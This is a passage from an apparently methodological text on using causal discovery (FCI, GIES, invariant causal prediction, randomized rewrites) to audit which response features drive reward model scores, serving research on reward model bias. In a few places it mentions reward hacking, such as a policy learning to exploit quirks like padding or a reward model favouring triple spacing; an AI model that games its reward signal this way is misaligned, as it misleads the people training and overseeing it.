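FCI needs a suitable extra variable, such as a randomly assigned rewrite instruction, to draw a definite arrow from a feature to the score. An instruction that changes the feature is associated with it, and random assignment ensures that the feature did not cause the instruction. FCI then tests whether the instruction is independent of the score given the recorded features.

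The four features on the earlier list (length, correctness, politeness and formatting) all directly affect the score, but FCI identified them only as possible causes. We can add a random instruction that makes responses longer and politer. It affects the score only through these two features, so it is independent of the score among rewrites that match on all four. FCI then deletes the line between the instruction and the score, and draws definite arrows from length and politeness to the score. An instruction can therefore change several features at once, as long as they are all on the list.

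Properties of the original response that are missing from the table can still prevent FCI from establishing that length affects the score. Suppose the reward model is $S = D + 0.6L + \text{noise}$, where $D$ is detail, $L$ is length, the noise has a variance of 1, and the table omits detail. A random instruction lengthens half the responses by one unit and shortens the others by one unit, without changing their detail. Among rewrites of equal length, the instruction and the score have a correlation of −0.31, because the shortened responses were originally longer than the lengthened ones and so probably contain more detail. FCI therefore keeps the line between the instruction and the score, and length remains only a possible cause.

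The analyst can avoid this by replacing each column with a change, the value for the rewrite minus the value for the original. Detail is the same in both versions, so its change is zero, and the change in score depends only on the change in length. FCI can then draw the definite arrow. This works only if length and detail contribute separately to the score and the change in length varies between rewrites. If "make this longer" always added exactly 50 words, the instruction and the change in length would contain the same information, which violates faithfulness.

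Even when we use changes, a length instruction that also adds unrecorded detail can still produce a false arrow from length to the score. Another instruction that changes length and detail in different proportions will often reveal the error. For example, "add supporting detail" would raise the score by much more than its effect on length could explain.

### Edits that fix a feature and edits that shift it

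The instruction "Rewrite this in exactly 150 words" sets a response's length regardless of its original length, while "Add about 50 words" only shifts the length, so long responses stay longer than short ones. In cases A and B, length and detail correlate at 0.6 in the original responses. If the edits don't change detail, setting length to randomly chosen values reduces this correlation to 0, while randomly shifting length up or down by one unit reduces it only to 0.42.

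Joint Causal Inference accepts both kinds of edit and does not require the user to specify which kind was made. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) presents a stricter algorithm, which allows hidden common causes but takes its experimental data from edits that fix a variable.

Changing one feature of a text without changing others is difficult. To cut a 300-word answer to 150 words, a rewriter usually has to remove content. Researchers call an intervention that changes several variables at once a "fat-hand" intervention. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, gives an example from image generation. The prompt "An old man at a church" produced grim, seated white men. Adding "Asian" produced smiling, standing men in brighter scenes.

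Either kind of edit can also mislead an analyst about the arrows between features. If the instruction "add supporting detail" also lengthens responses, this shows how the rewriter adds detail, and the original writer may do it differently. To study the original writer, the analyst should give that writer the random instructions and collect new responses. The arrows into the score describe the reward model in both designs.

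### Two instructions and two unknown effects

When instructions change more than one feature, simple algebra can recover the separate effects. Suppose that in case A, where the score depends on detail and not on length, two instructions produce these average changes relative to the neutral rewrite:

| Instruction | Change in length | Change in detail | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make this longer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
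| Add supporting detail | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each instruction taken alone is misleading, since "make this longer" does raise the score. Write $\beta_L$ and $\beta_D$ for the effects of one unit of length and one unit of detail. If the effects add up, then

$$1.0\,\beta_L + 0.5\,\beta_D = 0.5,$$

$$0.4\,\beta_L + 1.0\,\beta_D = 1.0.$$

Subtracting 0.4 times the first equation from the second gives $0.8\,\beta_D = 0.8$, so $\beta_D = 1$ and $\beta_L = 0$. In case B, the same rewrites would raise the score by 0.6 and 0.24, and the solution would be $\beta_L = 0.6$ and $\beta_D = 0$. Both answers are correct, even though neither instruction changes only one feature. This is again the method of instrumental variables, with two instruments for two features.

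The calculation depends on three conditions:

- **There are at least as many distinct instructions as features that they change.** The instructions must also change the features in clearly different proportions. If each average change in score has a standard error of 0.025, the estimates above have standard errors of about 0.035. If the second instruction instead changed length by 0.9 and detail by 0.6, much like the first, the standard errors would rise to 0.13 for length and 0.22 for detail.
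- **The instructions change no unlisted feature that affects the score.** Suppose "add supporting detail" also makes answers more accurate, which adds 0.3 points. The solution becomes −0.19 for length and 1.38 for detail, so the reward model seems to penalise length when it ignores it.
- **The effects are additive.** If a unit of detail is worth more in a long response than in a short one, no single pair of numbers describes the reward model. The analyst can check this by giving some responses both instructions at once and comparing the result with the prediction.

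With exactly two instructions and two features, the equations have a solution even when the conditions fail, so a good fit is not evidence that they hold. A third instruction provides a check. In the example with improved accuracy, the false solution predicts that an instruction that adds one unit of filler would lower the score by 0.19 points, but the actual change would be zero.

This method is also robust to random labelling errors, which created a false arrow from length to the score in the unedited data. It uses average changes, in which random errors largely cancel. With 400 rewrites and a labelling noise variance of 1, the average change in detail has a standard error of 0.07. But if a labeller adds half a unit to the detail label for every unit of length, the error is systematic and averaging does not remove it. The recorded changes in detail would then be 1.0 and 1.2, and the solution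 would give length a false effect of −0.5.

### Equivalence classes and GIES

Edits can also narrow the set of graphs that fit the data. Without edits, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) extends this rule to experiments that fix variables. Each experiment removes the arrows into the variables it fixes, because their usual causes no longer affect them. The two graphs remain equivalent only if the arrows left in every experiment also connect the same pairs of variables.

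For example, suppose detail and length both affect the score, and the analyst cannot tell from the unedited data which causes the other. Setting length to random values removes the line between them if detail causes length, but not if length causes detail, so the analyst can find the direction by checking whether detail still varies with length. In the earlier example, the total effect of length was either 0.60 or 1.20, depending on that direction.

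The rule requires that every variable be left unedited in at least one condition. If the analyst set the length of every response, a graph in which detail causes length would look the same as a graph with no connection between them. Including some unedited responses always meets this requirement.

Hauser and Bühlmann's algorithm, GIES (greedy interventional equivalence search), looks for the class of graphs that best fits the pooled data, with a penalty for complexity. It assumes that no common causes are missing, that the analyst knows which variables each experiment fixes, and that fixing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. Rewrites often violate all three assumptions. The equivalence rule itself, however, also holds for experiments that change how a single variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them.

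GIES has a more basic drawback for reward models. The analyst already knows that any arrow between a feature and the score points to the score, but not whether the feature affects the score or only shares a missing common cause with it. GIES can't be used to decide this because it assumes that there are no missing common causes, so it is more useful for the arrows between features.

### Invariant causal prediction

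Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016, and Mooij and colleagues treat it as a special case of their framework. Invariant causal prediction looks for features whose relation to the score is the same under every instruction. For each possible set of features, it predicts the score from that set and rejects the set if the prediction errors differ between instructions. It then reports the features that belong to every set it did not reject.

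With the two instructions in case A, the method gives these results:

- No features: rejected, because the average score differs between instructions.
- Length alone: rejected. In the original responses, each unit of length predicts 0.6 points. After "make this longer", scores are on average 0.10 points below this prediction, and after "add supporting detail", they are 0.76 above it.
- Detail alone: survives, because each unit of detail goes with one point under every instruction.
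- Length and detail: survives, with an effect of zero for length.

Only detail belongs to both surviving sets, so the method correctly reports detail.

The main assumption is that an instruction affects the score only through listed features. The reward model's weights stay the same, so rewrites meet this assumption if the list includes everything relevant that they change. If the list leaves something out, the method often rejects every set of features and reports no causes. This is safer than reporting a false cause, and the analyst learns that either the list or the form of the prediction is wrong.

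The method can also miss a cause that the instructions never change. If the only instruction in case A added filler, the scores would stay the same, so the method would not reject the set with no features. It would report no causes, even though detail affects the score. Its basic form also assumes that no unlisted property confounds the relation between the listed features and the score.

### Pairwise tests on image generators

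*BiasConnect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) used randomized variations in a simpler way to test whether correcting one bias in an image generator, such as showing too few women in an occupation, would change another, such as the range of ages. The study covered eight dimensions, including gender, age, ethnicity and clothing, in images of 26 occupations.

For each occupation, they wrote prompts that varied one dimension, for example asking for a male or a female musician, and generated 48 images per prompt. A second model labelled every image on all eight dimensions. To test whether gender affects age, they counted the images in each age group for each gender in the prompt and applied a chi-square test to the counts. They kept an arrow only if the p-value was below 0.0001.

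Such a strict cutoff makes sense with so many tests. Eight dimensions give 56 possible arrows per occupation, so a 5% cutoff would produce nearly three false arrows per occupation even if no dimension affected any other. But the strict cutoff misses many real effects, because with 48 images for each of two prompts and a yes-or-no label, a difference has to be about as large as 30% versus 70% to pass. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that one dimension does not affect another.

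The researchers then measured whether each effect was helpful. They calculated how far the distribution of an attribute such as gender was from an even split, both in the original images and in images that represented every ethnicity equally. For athletes, balancing ethnicity made gender less balanced, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. For librarians, varying the clothing also varied the emotions, because the model drew formally dressed librarians as serious and informally dressed ones as happy.

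Shukla and colleagues checked these estimates by applying a separate debiasing tool and comparing its side effects with the ones they had predicted. The correlation averaged 0.696 but ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, whose graph had only five arrows. This is reasonable evidence that the estimates are useful on average, though not for every occupation.

The arrows represent total effects, and the researchers acknowledge that the method cannot identify indirect ones. If gender changes clothing and clothing changes emotion, the graph may also contain an arrow from gender to emotion. Pairwise tests on a reward model would have the same weakness. In case B, they would show that "add supporting detail" raises the score, but not that the whole increase comes from the added length. They are still a quick way to find which features each instruction changes, and the two-instruction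 calculation needs that information.

### Testing a graph on new rewrites

Rewrites can also test a graph learned from unedited responses. The analyst fits an equation for the score, using only the features with arrows into the score, and keeps it fixed. A language model then rewrites new responses under randomly assigned instructions. The analyst measures the features before and after each rewrite, uses the equation to predict the change in score, and compares the prediction with the actual change relative to the neutral rewrite.

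Suppose the reward model is case A, and one analyst never recorded detail. That analyst's graph has an arrow from length to the score, with an effect of 0.6. Another analyst recorded detail and found the correct arrow. Their predictions are:

| Instruction | Change in length | Change in detail | Predicted from length | Predicted from detail | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make this longer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
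| Add supporting detail | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add filler | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The graph with the false arrow does well on "make this longer", because the rewriter adds about as much detail per unit of length as the original responses contain. It fails on the other two instructions, which break the usual connection between length and detail. A good test therefore includes edits that combine features in ways the original writer rarely did, because rewrites that resemble the original data mostly repeat the test the graph has already passed.

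The analyst should decide what counts as failure before looking at the results. One reasonable rule is to choose the smallest error that would matter in practice, such as 0.2 points, and collect enough rewrites to measure each average change to within about 0.05. The graph fails in any of these situations:

- The average prediction for an instruction is wrong by more than the chosen amount.
- The score changes by more than that amount when the edit altered only features with no path to the score.
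- The predictions for individual rewrites are no more accurate than predicting no change at all.

The way a test fails suggests why it failed. If changing a supposed cause does not change the score, the arrow is probably false, and confounding is a likely explanation. If the score moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount, the arrow may be correct and the equation wrong. If every instruction leaves a similar unexplained change in the score, the rewriter is probably altering something not on the list.

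If the rewriter did not change the target feature, the analyst should not count the result against the graph, because the rewrite tested nothing. If FCI returned only a possible cause, the graph makes no prediction about the effect of changing that feature, so the analyst should report that arrow as untested, neither confirmed nor refuted. The analyst should also run the same test on an ordinary regression with all the features. If the regression predicts just as well, the graph has not improved the predictions, though it may still help explain indirect effects.

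### When undecided arrows do not matter

An analyst may not need to determine the direction of every arrow, because two graphs can differ in a direction and still predict the same result for every edit of interest. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) bases a stopping rule on this. The procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the existing data, then repeatedly carries out an intervention for which their predictions differ and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models agree about every permitted intervention within a chosen limit, such as all edits that change at most two features.

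If the remaining models agree on all those interventions and the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model gives the right answer for them. For continuous quantities such as scores, the models only have to agree within a chosen tolerance. The analyst can check this agreement without knowing which model is true.

When the reward model responds to both detail and length, and the direction of the arrow between them is undecided, two graphs remain possible. They have the same arrows into the score, so they predict the same score for any rewrite whose final detail and length the analyst has measured. The analyst can therefore audit the reward model without knowing the direction. But the graphs give different total effects of detail (1.36 and 1.00 points, as calculated earlier), so the analyst needs to know the direction to predict how a policy's scores will change.

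An undecided mark between a feature and the score matters in both situations because it leaves unclear whether changing the feature would change the score.

Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with networks trained on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. More images of the original kind would not have revealed this, because colour and shape never conflicted in them. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before the remaining models agreed.

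The guarantee fails if the true model was never among the candidates. The researchers created such cases by studying networks that bypassed a component every candidate model relied on. The remaining models could then agree and still be wrong, with no sign of a problem. Checking each result with 20 randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees. With a reward model, the candidates are likely to share a similar flaw, because every graph over the same short list of features omits the same others. The analyst should therefore test some randomly chosen edits as well as those the graphs disagree on.

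## What a graph over a few designed features cannot show

Testing a graph with random edits exposes many errors, but a graph can pass every such test and still mislead a reader. Some limits come from which features are included and how the analyst defined them, and others come from who wrote the responses. More responses or better independence tests do not remove these limits, though the analyst can often work around them.

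### The graph depends on the list

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, define a direct cause relative to the variables under study, so adding a feature can replace a direct arrow with an indirect path. Suppose a reward model gives points for figures such as dates and percentages, and writers who add detail usually add figures. If the feature list includes detail but not figures, PC draws an arrow from detail to the score. Once the analyst adds a count of figures, the path runs from detail through figures to the score. The first graph is still correct, because adding detail in these writers' usual way does raise the score. But a developer might take it to mean that the model rewards detail itself, when detail without figures would gain nothing.

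FCI can mark a graph to show that a common cause is missing, as it did when Sani and colleagues left circles off their list of shapes. The mark would look the same whether the missing feature was correctness, tone or something nobody had thought of. FCI leaves no mark if the missing feature is unrelated to every listed one. For example, a reward model might take two points off for a wrong answer. If wrong answers are equally common among long and short responses, and among polite and rude ones, a graph over length and politeness will look the same as it would for a reward model that ignored correctness.

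A graph over a few designed features cannot show what an omitted feature does to the score, even if its other estimates are unbiased. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider an exhaustive list of causal factors implausible. They also write that omitting any factor necessarily biases the results, which is too strong a claim about the estimated effects of features on a score. If those effects add up, omitting a feature biases the estimate for length only when that feature is related to length, and random edits can break that relation.

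The analyst should therefore report how much of the score the listed features leave unexplained. The calculation needs responses that played no part in fitting the equation for the score. Write $s_i$ for a response's actual score, $\hat{s}_i$ for the score that the equation predicts, and $\bar{s}$ for the average score. The unexplained share is

$$U = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

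If the responses come from many prompts, the analyst should first subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the features. The unexplained share is 50% in case A, where the score depends on detail, and 82% in case B, where it depends on length.

The unexplained variance in a fixed reward model's scores has only three sources: features missing from the list, an equation of the wrong form, and errors in the feature labels. With human ratings, some would also come from random variation between people. Label errors alone can have a large effect. With the noisy labels from the earlier example, the unexplained share in case A rises from 50% to 75% for the same list of features. Repeated labels show how much of the total is due to labelling, and a more flexible model shows how much is due to the form of the equation. The rest is due to missing features. A useful report might read: "The features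 with arrows into the score explain 50% of its variance within prompts, and a flexible model of all ten features explains 55%."

The share also depends on how much a feature varies across the responses. If detail varied half as much in case A, it would explain only 20% of the variance, but one unit of detail would still add one point. A large unexplained share therefore does not mean the arrows in the graph are wrong.

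An analyst who discovers a missing feature can still use the old data. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (2014) presents COmbINE, an algorithm that accepts datasets with different but overlapping variables, collected under different experimental conditions. It reports which parts of the structure are the same in every causal model that fits the data and which vary. For example, the old dataset could record detail, length and score, and a newer one correctness, length and score. COmbINE cannot help with a feature that is missing from every dataset.

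### The same length can come from different edits

In an invented example, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that researchers study total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components. One of these, LDL, causes heart disease, and the other, HDL, prevents it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
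| High | High | High | 30% |

A treatment that brings someone's total cholesterol to "medium" could leave them with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on their HDL and LDL levels. With the proportions of high HDL and high LDL in the example, 61% of people with a medium total develop heart disease, but that figure is wrong for both groups. A randomized trial would not resolve this, because it would measure the effect of only the particular drug or diet it used. Spirtes and Scheines point out that researchers could not tell from the trial that another treatment could give a different result.

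Length has the same structure, because the effect of adding words depends on what those words say. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words of evidence and subtracts 0.2 points for every 100 words of padding. If a rewriter adds 100 words, of which 60 are evidence and the rest padding, the score rises by 0.22 points. If only 20 are evidence, it falls by 0.06. Both rewriters have followed the instruction to add 100 words. A more careful rewriter could have avoided an off-target change, such as fixing typos, but no rewriter can add words without adding some kind of content.

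The samples published by Reber and colleagues contain a similar ambiguity about sentiment, because the same instruction led GPT-4o to reverse a factual claim in one text and change a feeling in another. To make a description of a criminal justice degree negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree is "able" to do to what it is "unable" to do. The reward model ArmoRM gave the negative version 0.039 and the version changed back to positive 0.109. In an answer about relaxation techniques, GPT-4o made the advice "great" in one version and "frustrating" in the other, and the scores differed by only 0.008.

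Epidemiologists and philosophers have long argued about whether such effects are meaningful. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, examines consistency, a condition that links the outcome observed under a treatment to the outcome that would follow from assigning it. The link is unclear when the treatment has several versions. On his website, Hernán says that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?", for example, is not a good scientific question. People can reach the same weight through exercise, diet or illness, and these may have different effects on how long they live.

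The opposing view is that side effects are a practical problem and do not make the question meaningless. A post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) argues that the definition of a causal effect does not depend on the imperfect interventions people use to measure it. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, approaches the same dispute through structural causal models. This view is a good answer to the claim that the effect of sentiment is meaningless because rewriters also fix typos. It is less convincing for length, because a reward model computes its score from the whole text, and "this response, but 300 words long" does not specify which text to score.

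According to VanderWeele (2018), setting a variable to a value is a well-defined intervention if, for each individual, it leads to a single outcome or a single distribution of outcomes. Setting length to 300 words fails this test. Telling a particular language model to reach 300 words by adding evidence passes, because the versions it writes have a definite distribution of scores, and the analyst can estimate the average score by sampling.

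A precise instruction defines the feature, and this is also the best reply to the problem as a whole. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and note that changing the instruction changes the attribute under study. They contrast "more helpful" with "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification". The reply works for experiments, as long as the analyst reports the instruction and the rewriter along with the effect. It does not help with an arrow learned from unedited responses, because "length" there is a word count that different writers reached in different ways. In that case, the analyst can replace length with two features, words of evidence and other words, or test several instructions and report the range. In the example above, 100 extra words change the score by between −0.2 and +0.5 points.

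The ambiguity doesn't always matter, because an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and not for another, as Dong (2022) emphasises in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. For example, the cost of generating a response depends mostly on its length, so "add 100 words" has a fairly definite effect on cost, even if its effect on the score is ambiguous.

### When the writer changes

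The arrows between features depend on who or what wrote the answers, so they can change as a policy is trained. Suppose that half of a starting model's answers are detailed, half use lists, and the two features are independent. The reward model adds one point only if an answer has both. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the earlier formula for the best possible policy multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 7.4. After training, 71% of answers have both features. Lists appear in 88% of the detailed answers and 50% of the others, so the two features are no longer independent.

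Training does not always create such a link. If the reward model added one point for each property separately, both would become more common but remain independent under the same formula. The analyst therefore cannot assume either that the old feature graph still holds or that it has failed.

Total effects can change too, as they did for the terser writer in case B. Arrows into the score should last longer, because training the policy does not change the reward model's weights. The estimates by Reber and colleagues did stay stable when the correlations between features changed, but resampling existing texts is a milder change than a new writer. An arrow into the score can still fail in several ways:

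- **The listed feature stood in for a missing one.** In the earlier example, detail raised the score because it usually came with figures. A policy could learn to add detail without figures, and the arrow from detail would stop predicting the score.
- **The policy leaves the range of the original responses.** If scores rise up to 300 words and fall afterwards, a positive effect learned from short answers will have the wrong sign for long ones.
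- **The policy finds something new.** No graph learned from ordinary answers would include the triple spacing that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found one reward model to favour.
- **Developers retrain the reward model.** The graph then describes a function that is no longer in use.

A reward model also learns its patterns from particular responses, so the same kind of change can make it less accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on pairs labeled by a known formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two in the training data, then tested the models on responses like the training data and on new responses where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on the first set and 57.8% on the second, a drop of 9.8 points. With no correlation in training, accuracy still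 dropped from 69.3% to 64.5%, so about half of the 9.8-point drop occurred without any misleading correlation to learn from.

That experiment changed the test data but did not train a policy against the reward models. Reber and colleagues say it is not completely clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a language model trained on its scores. Until there is better evidence, the analyst should sample responses at several points during training, measure the same features in them, and check whether the old equation still predicts their scores.

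### When effects cancel

Cancelling effects violate faithfulness, which PC and FCI both assume, because they make two connected variables look independent. Suppose longer responses contain more repetition, $Q$, and a reward model likes length but dislikes repetition:

$$Q = 0.5L + \text{noise}, \qquad S = 0.4L - 0.8Q + \text{noise}.$$

Let length have a variance of 1 and the two noise terms have variances of 0.75 and 0.52, so that length, repetition and score each have a variance of 1. One unit of length directly adds 0.4 points to the score. It also adds 0.5 units of repetition, which lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. The total effect of length on the score is therefore zero, and so is their correlation.

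PC deletes the line between length and score in its first round of tests because length's effect through repetition cancels its direct effect. Length and score are independent overall but have a partial correlation of 0.43 given repetition, so the algorithm treats repetition as a collider. Given the constraint that the score causes nothing, FCI returns L o→ Q ↔ S. This graph omits length's direct effect and also implies that repetition does not affect the score, although each unit of repetition lowers the score by 0.8 points.

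The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines explain that, for many families of models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never take those values. In the example, the effects cancel only if the direct effect is exactly 0.4.

In a real sample, a test can also miss the correlation when the effects almost cancel. If the direct effect were 0.45, length and score would have a correlation of 0.05, and a test at the 5% level with 500 responses would miss it about 80% of the time. The test would miss the correlation more than half the time for any direct effect between about 0.31 and 0.49. More data narrows this range, but no single sample size is large enough for every case. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent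 Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, cite a proof by Robins and colleagues that, under the standard assumptions, no method of learning the equivalence class can have errors that shrink uniformly across all models. Their own estimator has this property for causal effects, but it needs a different assumption.

The coincidence argument is also weaker for reward models, because developers sometimes create the cancellation on purpose. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into groups by length and penalise a reward model during training if the distribution of its scores differs between groups, which pushes the score towards independence from length. They acknowledge that this independence is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to ignore length.

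Case A shows that removing the correlation between length and score does not ensure that length has no effect. As calculated earlier, subtracting 0.6 points per unit of length makes the two uncorrelated there, but padding an answer then lowers its score. PC would delete the line between length and score because they are uncorrelated. This kind of training may therefore hide an effect from the independence tests an analyst uses to look for it.

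A linear regression on all the features avoids this problem and gives the correct coefficients in both examples, as long as the list of features is complete. Editing responses also works if the analyst specifies which effect to measure. In the example with repetition, lengthening a response without repeating anything raises the score by 0.4 per unit, while lengthening it in the writer's usual way leaves the score unchanged. An analyst who suspects cancellation should check the regression before accepting a missing line in the graph.

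### Effects that reverse between prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use summaries and creative writing to explain why the prompt matters. Both can be too short or too long, but the best summary is more concise than the best story. They suggest a formula in which the score depends on the squared distance from an ideal level of conciseness, with a different ideal for each task.

For example, suppose the ideal conciseness is 8 for summaries and 4 for stories on a ten-point scale, and the reward model subtracts 0.1 times the squared distance from the ideal. Raising a response's conciseness from 5 to 7 then raises a summary's score by 0.8 points and lowers a story's by 0.8. The average effect is zero if the dataset contains equal numbers of each, and +0.4 if three quarters of the prompts ask for summaries, even though every individual score rises or falls by 0.8.

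Even a correct causal graph does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, or on which prompts. An arrow from conciseness to score means only that changing conciseness changes the score for at least some responses. If conciseness raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others, the two effects can cancel out over a balanced set of prompts. A test for linear relationships may then miss the connection and remove the arrow.

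The individual results from RATE suggest that an average can hide how much effects vary between samples. In eight of the samples published by Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote answers to Reddit questions to make them longer and shorter, and ArmoRM scored the rewrites. The longer rewrite scored higher in five samples and lower in three. The differences range from −0.009 to +0.010 and average 0.002. Some of this spread must come from incidental changes in wording, so eight samples cannot prove that the effect of length reverses. They do show that a small average is compatible with individual effects several times as large.

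The analyst can tell the difference by rewriting each response several times. If the results vary as much for one response as they do between responses, the spread comes from the rewriter. If some responses consistently gain and others consistently lose, the effect depends on the response or the prompt, and the analyst should estimate it separately for each type of prompt.

If two types of prompt are equally common, estimating the difference between a feature's effects on the two takes about four times as many responses as estimating its overall average effect with the same precision. The analyst should therefore choose a few types in advance, such as factual questions, how-to questions and creative tasks. Searching through many groupings afterwards will turn up some reversals by chance.

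Some combinations may barely occur in unedited responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of informal answers to professional questions, which are rare because the topic influences the tone. The data therefore contain almost no information about the effect of informality for those prompts. Rewriting can supply the missing combinations, though the analyst should first ask whether a policy would ever produce them.

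### A cause is not necessarily a flaw

Finding that a feature affects the score does not settle whether it should. Sani and colleagues discuss how users found that Google's image-labelling tool had called a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone crudely lightened the skin in the picture, the label changed to "monocular". The edit showed that skin colour influenced the label. The judgement that this was unacceptable came from a view about what an object label should depend on, which the experiment did not test or need to test.

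For most features of a response, it is less obvious whether the reward model should favor them. A model that gives longer answers higher scores may be rewarding padding, or it may be correctly scoring answers to prompts that ask for a thorough explanation. Favoring refusals is desirable when someone asks for help with a crime, but not when someone asks for a recipe.

Methods for removing biases start from a judgment about which factors should not affect the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues consider a reward model free of a bias if changing a "spurious" factor would leave its score the same. The developer chooses the factor, and nothing in the mathematics would prevent them from choosing correctness and training a reward model to ignore it. In a footnote, the researchers define "true" causality as the user's belief about what is true.

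Preference data do not always show what the human labellers wanted. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, on different kinds of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the data with simulated labels for both objectives on every prompt. When each objective appeared with only its usual kind of prompt in training, all three reward model designs were less than 55% accurate on the other combinations, where guessing would give 50%. The training data contained too little information about what someone focused on helpfulness would prefer on a prompt designed to elicit harm.

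It is better to write the standard down before learning the graph. For each feature and type of prompt, the developer can state whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same if that feature alone changes. Comparing these expectations with the measured effects then shows whether people disagree about what the reward model does or about what it should do. The comparison can also reveal a flaw where the graph has no arrow. For example, a reward model whose score did not depend on correctness would be useless for training a model to answer factual questions, even if it looked unbiased because it also ignored length, tone and formatting.
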